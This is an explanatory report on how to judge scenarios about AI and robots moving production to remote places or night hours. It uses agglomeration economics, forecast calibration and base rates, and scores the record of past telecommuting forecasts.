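# How reliable are scenarios about AI changing where and when work is done

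## Why work is where it is, and what a scenario about AI says will change

Most production today happens in or near cities and during the day, largely because workers need somewhere to live and time to sleep. Some authors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to weaken both patterns, because a business run entirely by AI and robots would have no workers with these needs.

In *The Emergence of the Nighttime Artificial Intelligence-Robot-Driven Economy*, Lee, Oh and Yi (2024) describe clusters of robot-run facilities on the edge of a city, on lots beside highways and railway lines or underground. The facilities share tools and power and do most of their work at night. In *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, Fang, Tao and Li (2026) think unstaffed factories could run much farther from cities. One of their candidate sites is the Atacama, a desert region of Chile and Argentina with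 dry air, strong sun, copper and lithium deposits, and few people.

A government deciding where to run a power line has to judge how far to believe scenarios like these, and so does a remote town considering borrowing money for an industrial park. By the end of this report, a reader should be able to break a scenario into claims that could turn out false, count how often similar claims came true in the past, and estimate the scenario's probability. The reader should also know what kind of news would justify changing that estimate.

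### Why firms crowd together

A firm in a large city pays more for floor space than it would in a small town, and usually more for staff too. It would be unlikely to stay unless the benefits of being there outweighed these costs. Economists call these benefits, which firms and workers get from being near each other, agglomeration.

Alfred Marshall devoted a chapter of *Principles of Economics* (1890) to why particular trades gather in particular places, and economists still classify the reasons much as he did. Boeri and Silva (2026), in *Marshall at the times of Marshall*, list his three reasons: a shared pool of workers, links between suppliers and their customers, and the spread of knowledge.

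The pool of workers is the easiest to see. A machinist who loses a job in a town with thirty machine shops can try the other twenty-nine, and a shop that needs a machinist quickly has a fair chance of finding one. In a town with a single shop, both have few alternatives. A supplier that only repairs moulds needs many mould users nearby, so it opens where they already are, and a lone plant elsewhere has to repair its own. Knowledge is harder to observe. Marshall wrote that where people in the same trade live close together, the mysteries of the trade are "in the air". Dauth (2010) opens a study of 56 industries in five German regions with this passage, and finds signs of all three forces there.

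Duranton and Puga (2020), in *The Economics of Urban Density*, report broad agreement among urban economists on an elasticity of productivity with respect to density of about 0.04, which means that a place twice as dense is a little under 3 per cent more productive. A city can easily be a hundred times as dense as the countryside around it, and if the same elasticity held over so wide a range, the city would be about 20 per cent more productive. Part of this gap might exist because productive firms and able workers choose cities in the first place. Researchers have tried to separate this effect from that of density in several ways, for instance by comparing American counties that won a large new plant with the runners-up, and Duranton and Puga conclude that density itself raises productivity.

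Researchers agree less on which of Marshall's reasons matters most. Boeri and Silva cite earlier research which found that the shared pool of workers was the most important in the modern American economy. Their own study of Britain between 1851 and 1911 found evidence for workers and knowledge, but only limited evidence for supplier links. The ranking matters for any forecast about robots because a plant with no staff doesn't need a pool of machinists, but still needs someone to repair its moulds.

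### What pushes them apart

Working near other people has benefits, but crowding stops all work from gathering in one enormous city. The most obvious problem is the price of land. Duranton and Puga cite an estimate that when one French city has twice the population of another, its prices are about 23 per cent higher for land at the centre and about 8 per cent higher for housing. Workers who pay more for housing need higher wages. Traffic is slower too, though only by about 3 per cent for each doubling of an American city's population. A typical tenant in a high-rise also spends 23 minutes a day waiting for lifts or riding in them.

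Energy and transport can draw work toward cities or away from them. Power may be cheaper beside a dam or in a sunny desert than in a city. A plant near its customers saves on shipping its products, while one near its raw materials saves on hauling them. Firms that make heavy, cheap goods have little choice of location, and mines and farms have almost none because they must be where the ore or soil is. Marshall singled out manufacturing for its freedom to choose its location, which helps explain why scenarios about machines moving away are usually about factories.

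As a city grows, the gains at first rise faster than the costs, but later the costs rise faster, so the net benefit follows a hill-shaped curve. Duranton and Puga add that the top of the curve seems fairly flat, so a city somewhat too large or too small loses little. This may be a reason for caution about predicting sudden moves, because a modest change in costs gives a firm only a modest reason to leave. Duranton and Puga also point to a coordination problem. No firm may want to be the first to move to a new location unless it expects others to follow, so a cheap and promising place can stay empty.

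### What happens when the workers leave the plant

"A factory cannot be built where workers cannot live," Fang and colleagues write. Workers need housing, schools, clinics, clean water and food near the plant before it opens, so a conventional plant can be built only where there is both energy and a habitable town. On this argument, a plant that needs no workers could be built wherever there is enough energy.

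The same reasoning works for cost. Fang and colleagues treat the choice of a site as a sum. Each candidate place has a cost for labour, another for energy, another for freight and so on; each cost gets a weight, and the firm picks the place with the smallest total. When robots take over, the weight on labour falls toward zero. A small example, with invented figures in dollars per unit of product, shows how the ranking can flip:

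| | Site near a city | Desert site |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 10 | 40 |
| Energy | 6 | 2 |
| Freight | 2 | 5 |
| Total with workers | 18 | 47 |
| Total without workers | 8 | 7 |

The table leaves out the cost of the robots, which it assumes is the same at both sites. With workers, the desert site is far more expensive, because the firm would have to bring people in and house them. Without workers, it is cheaper, but only by a dollar. If the desert's freight cost rose from $5 to $7, the site near the city would be cheaper again. Removing labour costs does make more sites viable, but the choice among them then depends on costs that had seemed minor compared with labour.

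This is why the location only seems free. The benefit also comes late. Fang and colleagues note that a factory where robots do 70 per cent of the tasks still needs its car park, break rooms, comfortable temperatures and shift rota for the people who do the other 30 per cent, so most of the savings come only when the last workers leave. And a free choice of site can bring factories back toward town. Fang and colleagues expect factories to move closer to their customers first, and only later to the places where machines run best. Lee and colleagues expect robot facilities to cluster and share equipment and energy, which looks much like agglomeration with machines in place of people.

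### Why the working day is a day

The argument about hours has the same form. McNamara and Marpu (2025), in *Exponential Shift*, estimate that people work about a third of the day, after rest, sleep and time off, while digital systems can run almost continuously. If anything, that estimate of human working time is too high. Eight hours is a third of one day, but a forty-hour week is only 24 per cent of the week's 168 hours.

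Firms can get around this with night shifts, and steelworks and hospitals never close. But most people prefer to work while it is light, so electricity demand rises during the day, when office workers turn on lights, screens and air conditioning at about the same time. A grid has to be large enough for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity at other times, and many suppliers charge less then. Lee and colleagues quote a tariff in Ontario, Canada, of 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour overnight and 15.1 cents at peak times. They add that night air helps to cool machines and that the roads are emptier at night.

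A plant without people could run at night and pay less for power. But its owner may well want it to run by day too, having paid for robots that earn nothing while idle. A firm that aims for high utilisation, the fraction of available hours in which a machine is working, runs day and night rather than mainly at night. The cheapest hours also don't have to fall at night. *How shifting power use can create a more affordable, reliable grid*, from the Canadian Climate Institute, describes industrial customers who have adjusted their demand for decades in return for lower rates. It also counts moving demand to sunny or windy hours as a way to shift load. On a grid with a lot of solar power, those hours could be around noon.

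### The words for judging a claim about the future

People use "scenario" and "forecast" as if they were the same thing, and much of the confusion about robots and remote factories starts there.

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold, with or without a stated probability. Lee and colleagues, for example, call the night-time robot economy a scenario, place it "sometime in the future" and give no odds. This is a reasonable approach, and it can help people notice consequences that nobody had thought about. But because the scenario has no deadline, there will never be a date when someone can say Lee and colleagues were mistaken.

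A structural scenario describes a change in a lasting pattern of an economy, such as where or when production happens. One company opening an unstaffed plant in Chile would be an event, whereas manufacturers routinely choosing deserts over ports would be a structural change. Structural changes are hard to check because they don't happen on a single date, so someone has to decide in advance how much movement counts.

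A forecast is a claim about the future that will prove true or false by a stated date. Fang and colleagues come close to making one when they say consumer electronics would take five to eight years to shift from its current centres in Asia toward regional assembly hubs, which means between 2031 and 2034. To be a forecast, their claim would also have to state what share of assembly must move.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty remote towns a 20 per cent chance of having an unstaffed factory by 2035. If about ten of them get one, the forecaster was well calibrated on that question. A single town would show almost nothing, since a 20 per cent chance is compatible with either outcome. It is therefore better to collect many forecasts before judging a forecaster.

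A sensible starting point for a number like 20 per cent is the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the outcome occurred. In another invented example, if forty earlier announcements had promised that a new technology would bring jobs to a remote town, and the jobs had come in four cases, the base rate would be 10 per cent. The forecaster then adjusts that figure for whatever is special about the current case.

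A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to supply it, and there is usually more than one candidate. For a robot factory in the Atacama, the class might be earlier forecasts of factories without workers, or earlier forecasts that work would leave the cities, and the two could easily give different answers. Someone who believes the scenario may reject both. Fang and colleagues write of a geography of production with "no historical precedent", and Lee and colleagues think that AI, unlike every earlier technology, could take people out of the centre of work. If they are right, past cases are a poor guide to what the machines will be able to do. The objection is weaker for the scenario's later steps, because a firm that owns capable robots still has to decide whether to leave its suppliers and customers for a cheaper site, and firms have faced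 that choice many times.

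## Writing the scenario as claims that can be checked

Before anyone can count how often similar forecasts came true, they need to identify the claims in a scenario. Both test scenarios mostly describe what could happen. They contain few firm claims, and those often lack a number, a place or a date.

### The night-time robot economy

Lee and colleagues, an architect and two business researchers, wrote their chapter for *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainability*, edited by Walker, Wendt and colleagues (2024). They make the strong assumption that artificial general intelligence will exist, meaning AI that can set up and run businesses and whole economies on its own. One company-wide AI would do the work of the bookkeepers, lawyers, managers and salespeople while directing many robots. Firms would need fewer and fewer people, and in the end none. The table summarizes how they contrast this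 economy with today's.

| | Human economy | AI and robot economy |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | People with tools | AI and the robots it directs |
| Hours | Mostly daytime, on working days | Any hour, but mainly at night |
| Place | Cities, close together | Suburbs and countryside, spread out |
| Labour | Expensive | Cheap, because one AI runs many robots and firms share them |
| Energy | High use, much of it at peak prices | Low use, at off-peak prices |
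| Infrastructure | Crowded at peak hours | Off-peak use, with more local production |
| Materials | Products end up as waste | AI tracks parts so that firms can reuse them |

Lee and colleagues base their argument about place mainly on rent, since a firm without staff has less reason to pay for a central address. Robots also tolerate a wider range of temperatures than people do and don't need finished interiors. On a floor with no people, they can run without the speed limits and safety distances that slow them down when they work beside people. Lee and colleagues expect city centres to lose offices and gain living space as firms move out.

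In the scenario, work would move into the night to use cheap power, cool air and empty roads. Customers would order goods during the day, a local plant would make them overnight, and driverless vehicles would deliver them before sunrise. The same vehicles could carry passengers by day. Construction, street cleaning and waste collection would also move to those hours.

These savings are plausible, and they add up. But Lee and colleagues note in their comparison that robots would also work during the day, but would be more profitable at night. So their claim is about the share of work done at night, and they don't say how large that share would be.

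### The Machine Climate Advantage

Fang and colleagues score robots on four measures, which together make up a "capability space". Dexterity is roughly the share of a job's steps that machines can do. Generalisation is how easily a robot switches to a new product or task. The other two are reliability and the ability to combine touch with vision. For three industries, Fang and colleagues estimate today's scores and the thresholds beyond which they expect the industry's geography to change abruptly. They count years from March 2026.

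| | Consumer electronics | Aircraft | Fresh food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterity, now and needed | 0.70, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.40, above 0.90 |
| Generalisation | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| Reliability | 0.99, above 0.995 | 0.997, 0.999 | 0.97, above 0.90 |
| Touch with vision | 0.40, none given | 0.35, none given | 0.20, 0.70 |
| Years until the change | 5 to 8 | 10 to 15 | 8 to 18 |
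| Dates | 2031 to 2034 | 2036 to 2041 | 2034 to 2044 |
| New pattern | Regional assembly hubs | Regional assembly hubs | Small plants on farms and in city centres |

For food, the rule is that dexterity multiplied by reliability must exceed 0.90. Neither score can be higher than 1, so each must be above 0.90. The shorter food dates are for berries and leafy greens, and the longer ones are for meat and ready meals.

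Fang and colleagues describe three routes by which better robots could change where goods are made. In "weight inversion", labour stops being the main cost in choosing a site, so being close to customers matters more. This is the main route for electronics. In "batch collapse", robots switch between products so quickly that small plants become profitable. Once the smallest profitable plant makes less than one metropolitan area buys, each area can have its own. They expect this route to change aircraft manufacturing, where a single assembly line now costs $2 billion to $5 billion. In "human-infrastructure decoupling", a plant needs no workers, so it doesn't have to be near a town.

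They arrange the results in three phases. Factories go first where wages are low, then where customers are close, and finally "where machines run best". The last phase is the Machine Climate Advantage. Dry air slows corrosion and keeps condensation off cameras, steady temperatures reduce strain on parts, and strong sun provides power. Their main example is the corridor from Denver to Colorado Springs, which gets more than 300 sunny days and about 400 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,200 millimetres in Shanghai. They estimate that precision parts there would run 1.5 to 2 times as long between failures as on the humid Gulf Coast. Their other candidates include the Atacama, interior Australia, the interior of the Arabian Peninsula, Iceland and Greenland.

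Fang and colleagues are open about how rough this is. They call their thresholds order-of-magnitude estimates and leave the empirical testing to future work.

### Finding the claims

Looking at the verbs helps show what an author has committed to. Fang and colleagues write that the Atacama "could become a node for autonomous mineral processing", so they won't have been wrong if it never does. Lee and colleagues write that robot-run businesses "will primarily operate at night", which would be false if such businesses became common and worked mostly by day.

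A sentence with "will" or "likely" in it usually still needs work before anyone can check it. Five questions cover most of what is missing:

1. What moves? It could be factories, output, jobs or electricity use.
2. From where to where? The places need borders, so that a plant is either inside or outside.
3. How much? A single plant is an event, so the claim needs a share or a count.
4. By when?
5. Who would measure it, and from which records?

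The claim that factories will go where machines run best does badly on this list. It has no date, because the three timelines describe electronics assembly moving closer to shoppers and chip plants, aircraft assembly closer to airlines, and food processing closer to farms and city centres. Fang and colleagues mention food plants beside greenhouses in deserts and the Arctic, but only as one possibility among several. Robots assembling phones in Ohio in 2033 would support their second phase, but would be very little evidence that factories will move to the Atacama.

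Fang and colleagues offer an index of how concentrated production is, which is useful for stating how much a scenario expects production to shift. The index is the sum of the squares of each region's share of world output. Suppose one region makes 80 per cent of the world's phones and two others make 10 per cent each. The index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. If the shares change to 40, 30 and 30 per cent, it falls to 0.34. Fang and colleagues predict a sudden drop like this one.

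But the index only measures how spread out production is, not where it is. If every phone factory in Shenzhen moved to the Atacama, the index wouldn't change. A claim about remote places has to name them and state their share of production.

### Splitting the claim into four links

Suppose a mayor reads that robot factories will bring prosperity to remote towns. At least four things have to go right for that to happen:

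- **Capability:** machines can do the work without people on site.
- **Adoption:** firms buy the machines and run them.
- **Relocation:** firms put them in the new place, or run them at the new hours.
- **Local benefit:** people who live in the new place end up better off.

Each claim in the scenario can be true even if the next one is false. A robot may be able to assemble a phone but cost more than the workers it would replace. A firm may buy the robots but install them in its existing factory. A new plant may open in a town without hiring anyone.

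Evidence for an early link can make the whole chain seem better supported than it is. A video of a robot threading a cable is evidence about capability, but it is little help in deciding whether a town in northern Chile should borrow money for an industrial park. That decision depends on all four links, each with its own probability.

It is easier to judge whether production will relocate, and whether the new location will benefit, by asking separately where the machines, workers, supervisors and income will be. In an ordinary factory town, all four are in roughly the same place, so people talk about "production" moving as if it were one thing. An unstaffed plant can separate them. The machines could be in the desert, the repair crew in the nearest port and the supervisors in Santiago, while the profits go to shareholders abroad.

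A hypothetical plant in a remote town sells $100 million of goods a year. It spends $60 million on materials from elsewhere, $12 million on robots and software, $8 million on power from a distant solar farm and $3 million on supervisors in a city. Its owners and lenders receive $15 million. The remaining $2 million goes to local taxes and repairs. National statistics would show $100 million of new sales from the region, but the town would receive only 2 per cent of it.

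Lee and colleagues also warn that wealth could concentrate in a few advanced technology companies and increase inequality. So even if their scenario came true in every detail, the places with the robots might not gain much.

### Being able to build anywhere

The most important step in the argument for remote factories, and the easiest to get wrong, is going from where a firm could build to where it will. A factory without workers could be built in more places, including the desert, but it could also be built anywhere that was possible before. Shenzhen, for example, will still have electricity, suppliers and a port. Having more possible sites is therefore not evidence that firms will choose the remote ones.

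Fang and colleagues give longer machine life as a reason to choose the desert. Their formula for choosing a site includes local climate along with energy, market access and transport. How much climate matters depends on the cost of failures. If repairs and lost output make up 3 per cent of a product's cost, doubling the time between failures saves about 1.5 per cent. The cost of a long truck journey to a port could easily cancel that saving.

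Clean, dry outdoor air also can't be worth more to a firm than the cost of drying and filtering the air inside a building somewhere else. Chip makers already keep the air in their plants far cleaner and steadier than any desert's, and many of those plants are in humid Taiwan. A desert climate would be worth more to a plant that works partly outdoors.

The two scenarios also differ on where robots will work. Lee and colleagues expect them at the edges of existing cities, where firms can share equipment and deliver before breakfast. Fang and colleagues eventually expect them in dry, sunny places. The outskirts of Shanghai fit only the first description, and the Atacama fits only the second. The working hours differ too, because a plant that relies on cheap solar power has a reason to work by day, whereas Lee and colleagues' scenario relies on cheap power at night.

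Denver makes this worse. Fang and colleagues describe it as the largest metropolitan economy in the Mountain West and one of the most desirable American cities to live in. If unstaffed factories filled the edges of Denver, the claim about machine climate would seem right, and so might Lee and colleagues' claim about suburbs, but the broader idea that production will leave cities for empty places would be wrong. Anyone scoring the scenario should decide beforehand which of these claims Denver counts towards.

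### Seven stoppages a day

Both scenarios need plants that run for long periods without anyone inside, which is a demanding requirement. Fang and colleagues say such a plant would need only energy, raw materials, computation and "periodic remote maintenance".

Suppose a product passes through 50 robot stations, and each does its job correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. A cycle succeeds only if all 50 stations do their jobs correctly. The chance of that is 0.9999 to the power of 50, or about 0.995, so roughly 0.5 per cent of cycles fail. At one cycle a minute, the line runs 1,440 cycles a day and stops about seven times.

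Robots can clear some stoppages themselves by trying again or setting a faulty part aside, and better AI should make them better at recovering. But even if they cleared nine stoppages in ten, the plant would still need a person about five times a week. A technician can drive to a plant on the edge of a city within the hour, but in the desert the line has to wait unless someone lives nearby. Frequent repairs therefore favour Lee and colleagues' suburbs over the Atacama, where the plant would need some of the housing and services that running without staff was supposed to make unnecessary.

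The thresholds in the capability space look low compared with these figures. If the reliability score is the chance that a single step succeeds, a 50-station line at the electronics threshold of 0.995 would fail in about 22 per cent of cycles. A plant could cross the food threshold with today's reliability of 0.97 if its robots were dexterous enough, yet Fang and colleagues describe 0.97 as insufficient for unsupervised work where hygiene is critical.

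More reliable stations would solve this problem. If each station failed once in a million cycles instead of once in ten thousand, the same line would stop about once every two weeks, and a desert plant could run with occasional repair visits. So a forecaster who wants early evidence about remote factories might learn more from the number of repair visits per month than from videos of robots performing at their best.

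### Whether it is fair to score a scenario

Many people who write scenarios for a living would object to all this. A scenario, they would say, isn't meant to come true.

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents scenario planning as a way to make better decisions "without trying to predict the future". The French government, the American military and the research institute RAND began using the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Planners usually write a small set of contrasting futures and then test a strategy against each of them. Chermack and colleagues argue that this can counter overconfidence, expose hidden assumptions and lead organisations to keep their options open. If a company writes three incompatible futures, at least two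 of them must be wrong, but this does not mean the company planned badly.

For example, in 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre would connect NASA with private companies and international partners. Many leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own. But the idea of connecting partners survived, and the centre later formed new alliances and created the post of chief technologist.

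This is good evidence that a scenario can be useful without a probability attached, but accuracy still mattered. The unpopular future turned out to be broadly right, since private companies now fly NASA's astronauts. The scenario would have been much less useful if it had pushed the centre toward something that never happened.

Writing scenarios doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from them. Chermack and colleagues also summarise research on the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies have to publish. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or used them in decisions, and the variety of assumptions left room for companies to pick futures that made them look good.

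Scenarios and forecasts are also harder to separate in practice than in principle. In *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), Shell warns that its scenarios are "not intended to be projections or forecasts". One of the three, Horizon, is normative, meaning that Shell assumed a goal, limiting warming to 1.5°C, and worked out how the world might reach it. Missing that goal would not make Horizon wrong. The other two are exploratory and start from plausible assumptions without a fixed ending. Yet on the same web page as the warning, Shell also states that energy emissions are "likely within a decade" to peak, which is a forecast that anyone can check in 2036.

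The same distinction applies to the robot scenarios. It would be unfair to call Lee and colleagues wrong if no city ever looks like their drawings, but they also argue that cost savings are "likely to stimulate the development of an independent nighttime economy". Fang and colleagues go further, giving ranges of years for three industries and saying that their framework yields "specific, testable predictions" about future manufacturing hubs. Statements about what is likely, or when it will occur, are claims about the future, and it is reasonable to check them against what happens.

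Lee and colleagues' claims depend on AI being able to run businesses alone. If AI can't do that by the deadline, their assumption about timing was wrong, but their claim about night work remains untested.

Authors can score their own long scenario against what later happens. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop. They called it "one of many possible futures" but also wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the five authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), compared the scenario's first year with events. The scenario's forecast for the best score on a standard software test was 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. Its forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue was $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Overall, Lifland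 and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

Seven of the exercise's 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want one topic to dominate, so they averaged by category and got 58 to 66 per cent. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent. Both methods are defensible, so it is better to choose one before the results are in. The verbal predictions were even harder to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted their prediction that companies would update models "frequently" as correct, but a reader replied that they had never said how often that was.

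Scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether each is plausible, while forecasters think people can estimate the odds. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) describe this dispute and recommend combining the two approaches. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried this in *Future Indices* with three scenarios about the technology rivalry between the United States and China. They broke each scenario into near-term predictors, found at least one measure for each predictor, and asked a crowd to forecast the measures.

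Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026), in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turned a similar idea into a procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. They divide a scenario into drivers, find signals for each driver, and turn the signals into questions with definite answers. They keep the questions whose answers would be most informative to decision-makers, and revisit the scenario when an answer surprises them. For a desert factory, one driver could be the need for technicians, and a signal could be a fall in repair visits. The question might then be whether, before the end of 2028, any large factory will run for 30 days without a person entering it.

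The objection is right that a scenario as a whole can't be true or false the way a forecast can. But the individual claims inside it can still be true or false, and a government or town deciding whether to spend money will rely on those claims.

### One claim from each scenario, rewritten

The sentence about working primarily at night could become this:

*In 2035, unstaffed factories and warehouses in Ontario will use more than half of their electricity between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.*

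Lee and colleagues name neither a year nor a region for this claim, so a checker has to choose both. Ontario is convenient because they use its overnight tariff as their example. The tariff covers eight hours, a third of the day, so a plant running steadily around the clock would use about 33 per cent of its electricity then. A threshold of half a site's electricity use would separate night work from constant work. "Unstaffed" could mean that no workers are on the floor for at least 90 per cent of operating hours. If Ontario has fewer than 20 such sites in 2035, there are too few to test the claim about timing, and the scenario has failed on adoption or capability. Electricity meters make night use easy to check, though a plant with large batteries could buy power at night and work by day. Robot operating hours would be a better measure if owners published them.

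For Fang and colleagues, phone assembly is the best candidate because it has the earliest dates:

*In 2034, at least half of the smartphones sold in North America will come from North American plants where machines do at least 90 per cent of the assembly steps.*

The condition about machines is needed because phone assembly can move for other reasons. Fang and colleagues treat Apple's shift of some iPhone assembly to India as an early sign of their scenario, but acknowledge that geopolitics is currently driving it. A high tariff could bring phone factories to Texas that employ thousands of ordinary workers, and under a carelessly worded claim, that would count as a success for robots. The 90 per cent figure is close to Fang and colleagues' own threshold, at which about six of 75 steps still need people.

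Here is how the two claims break down by link:

| | Night work in Ontario | Phones in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A site can run for a month with nobody on the floor | Robots can fit cables, batteries and seals, and switch to a new model within a day |
| Adoption | At least 20 such sites are operating | Phone makers use these robots for most of their assembly |
| Relocation | The sites use more than half of their electricity at night | At least half of the phones sold in the region come from plants there |
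| Local benefit | No claim by Lee and colleagues | No claim by Fang and colleagues |

Neither claim covers the Atacama. A separate claim for remote places could read: *by the end of 2044, at least ten unstaffed factories, each selling at least $100 million of goods a year, will be operating in the Atacama or interior Australia.* Fang and colleagues' longest timeline ends that year. Plants that process local ore shouldn't count, because mining companies have reasons to build those near the mines even without robots.

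A town would also have to add its own claim about local benefit, since the scenario lacks one. It could ask whether, five years after a plant opens, the typical household's income has grown faster there than in similar towns without a plant.

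## Scoring the forecasts of telecommuting

Telecommuting, which recent writers usually call remote work, means doing a job from home, or from an office near home, over a telecommunications link. Forecasters have promised since around 1970 that it would make the daily trip to the office unnecessary, and most of their deadlines have passed, so their forecasts can be checked. Their reasoning was similar to that about robot factories. If a new technology removes the reason for working in a particular place, the work should move elsewhere.

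### What the forecasters wrote

Jack Nilles, a former NASA engineer, coined the word "telecommuting" and led one of the first large studies of it, starting in 1973 during an oil crisis. According to Government Executive's *The Invention of Telecommuting*, he mainly wanted firms to break up into small satellite offices, rather than have people work at home, so that clerks could report to the nearest office instead of driving downtown.

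The most sweeping forecast is also the hardest to trace. Later writers say that in 1971 the telephone company AT&T expected all Americans to be working from home by 1990. Without AT&T's own wording, it is unclear whether the company was predicting what people would do or describing what its network could make possible, so it is safer not to score the forecast.

In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler wrote of the "electronic cottage", a home that would again be a workplace. *Remote Work, Redux* (Hummel, 2021) quotes his claim that the coming years "could shift literally millions of jobs" out of factories and offices. Toffler gave no date and said only that the shift could happen. But the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993) summarises the prediction with "would" instead of "could", so anyone scoring the summary would judge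 him more harshly than the book deserves.

Two of Nilles's numerical forecasts are available here only secondhand. Interesting Ideas' *Work From Home*, a 1981 news story that its author has reposted, reports his estimate that up to 10 million people might be telecommuting by 1990 if trends stayed favourable. *Commodore Advert*, a web page about an old computer advertisement, paraphrases his forecast that 15 to 20 per cent of Americans would work from home by 1992.

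The management writer Peter Drucker went further, writing in a 1989 article that in 20 years Japanese office workers might still travel to downtown towers, but nobody else in the developed world would. Route Fifty's *50 years of bold predictions about remote work* dates his verdict on commuting to 1993, but Mokhtarian, Salomon and Choo (2005), in *Measuring the measurable*, found it in the 1989 article. The earlier date matters because it puts the forecast's deadline at 2009.

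In 1993 the US Department of Transportation estimated that 2 million employees were telecommuting and that 7.5 to 15 million, or 5.2 to 10.4 per cent of the labour force, would be by 2002. It expected about half of them to use telework centres, which are shared offices near people's homes, and the average telecommuter to stay away from the main office three or four days a week. The department called these estimates highly uncertain. PlannersWeb's *Telecommuting* (1993) suggested that telecommuters "may ultimately" hold 15 to 20 million jobs, but gave no date. In 1999 the statistician Norman Nie predicted that at least 25 per cent of the American workforce would be telecommuters or home office workers by 2005.

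Forecasts like these also change as people copy them. Mokhtarian (1996), in *The information highway*, describes how her colleague Ilan Salomon checked a published forecast that telecommuting might replace 12 per cent of all trips. The forecast cited three sources, but one contained no such forecast, and another relied on three further studies, at least one of which gave no figure either. Anyone collecting old forecasts to work out a base rate has the same problem, because the most quotable versions spread most.

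### Three ways to count

Suppose a firm has 100 employees. Twenty work at home only on Fridays, five do so every day, and the rest never do. Then 25 per cent of the staff work at home at least sometimes, 5 per cent mainly work at home, and 9 per cent of working days are spent at home. All three figures are correct, so a forecaster who doesn't say which one they are predicting can later choose the one that makes the forecast look most accurate.

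*A Synthetic Approach to Estimating the Impacts of Telecommuting on Travel* (Mokhtarian, 1998) used plausible values for each step of the estimate and found that 6.1 per cent of workers telecommuted at all, but only 1.5 per cent on any given day. Mokhtarian and colleagues later listed counts of home workers for 1997 that ranged from 3.6 million to 11.1 million. Some surveys included people who worked at home once a month, while others included only those with a formal arrangement. A few probably counted people whose work at home was a second job.

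Organizations that counted telecommuters sometimes had an interest in the result. A trade association's 1999 survey found 19.6 million telecommuters. Its 2000 survey used a stricter definition and found 16.5 million teleworkers, but a later document on the association's website gave 23.6 million, calculated by applying the 2000 survey's growth rate to a total from the 1999 survey. Mokhtarian and colleagues suggest, in what they call a cynical view, that the sponsors didn't want to publish a number that had fallen.

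The table compares the American figures. The middle column comes from the Census Bureau, which asks how people usually got to work in the previous week. Those figures include farmers and self-employed people, so the one for 1980 overstates how many office workers worked at home. The figures for spring 2020 are from three surveys that COMPASS, an Idaho planning agency, collected in a presentation.

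| | Work at home at least sometimes | Mainly at home | Working days at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | | 2.3% | |
| 1990s | 10 to 12% at least monthly (1998) | 3% (1990) | about 1.5% |
| 2017 to 2019 | 8% of employees at least weekly (2017–18) | 5.7% (2019) | 5 to 7% (2019) |
| Spring 2020 | 40 to 62% | | |
| 2021 to 2023 | | 17.9% (2021), 13.8% (2023) | 28% (mid-2023) |

### How the forecasts did by their own deadlines

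| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilles: up to 10 million telecommuters | 1981 | 1990 | About 4 million |
| Nilles, as retold: 15 to 20% of Americans at home | 1982 | 1992 | Between 2 and 5% of the labour force |
| Drucker: office commuting gone outside Japan | 1989 | 2009 | Most office workers still commuted |
| Department of Transportation: 7.5 to 15 million telecommuters | 1993 | 2002 | 10 to 11 million on a broad count, 3.4 million on a narrow one (2001) |
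| Nilles: 24.7 million telecommuters | 1990s | 2000 | 16.5 million |
| Nie: at least 25% of the workforce | 1999 | 2005 | 3% mainly at home in 2000, and still only 8% of employees at home weekly in 2017–18 |

The forecasts that missed were all too high, but whether a forecast missed can depend on its wording. In the first row, "up to 10 million" only sets a ceiling, and 4 million is under it, so Nilles could say that he was right. Nie could say the same if working at home includes taking work home in the evening. The Department of Transportation reported in 1993 that, by that definition, about 30 per cent of the labour force already worked at home at least part of the time, so his forecast had come true before he made it.

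The official forecast did best, and its range contains the broad count, but it overestimated how often people would telecommute. Its low end was 7.5 million people staying away from the office three days a week, or 22.5 million days a week. About 10.5 million people actually telecommuted, and Mokhtarian and colleagues cite a review of eight studies with an average of 1.2 days a week, which makes roughly 12.6 million days a week. Even the low end of the forecast was nearly twice that. The forecast also expected between 3.8 and 7.5 million people to use telework centres, but Mokhtarian and colleagues put the actual number in the late 1990s at probably only hundreds.

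Nilles deserves some credit for publishing his forecasting errors. *Applied Futures Research*, from his consulting firm JALA, compares his forecasts with survey results. He forecast 2.4 million telecommuters for 1990, when a survey found 3.4 million, and 7.8 million for 1994, when the survey figure was 9.1 million. He assumed growth of about 18 per cent a year after 1996, but on Mokhtarian and colleagues' reading of the surveys, the number stayed at around 10 to 11 million from 1997 to 2001. In *Commentary* in the mid-1980s, he correctly expected most telecommuters to split their time between home and another workplace, which most popular accounts got wrong. In 1991, 79 per cent of telecommuters worked fewer than 35 hours a week at home.

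### Why the numbers started too high

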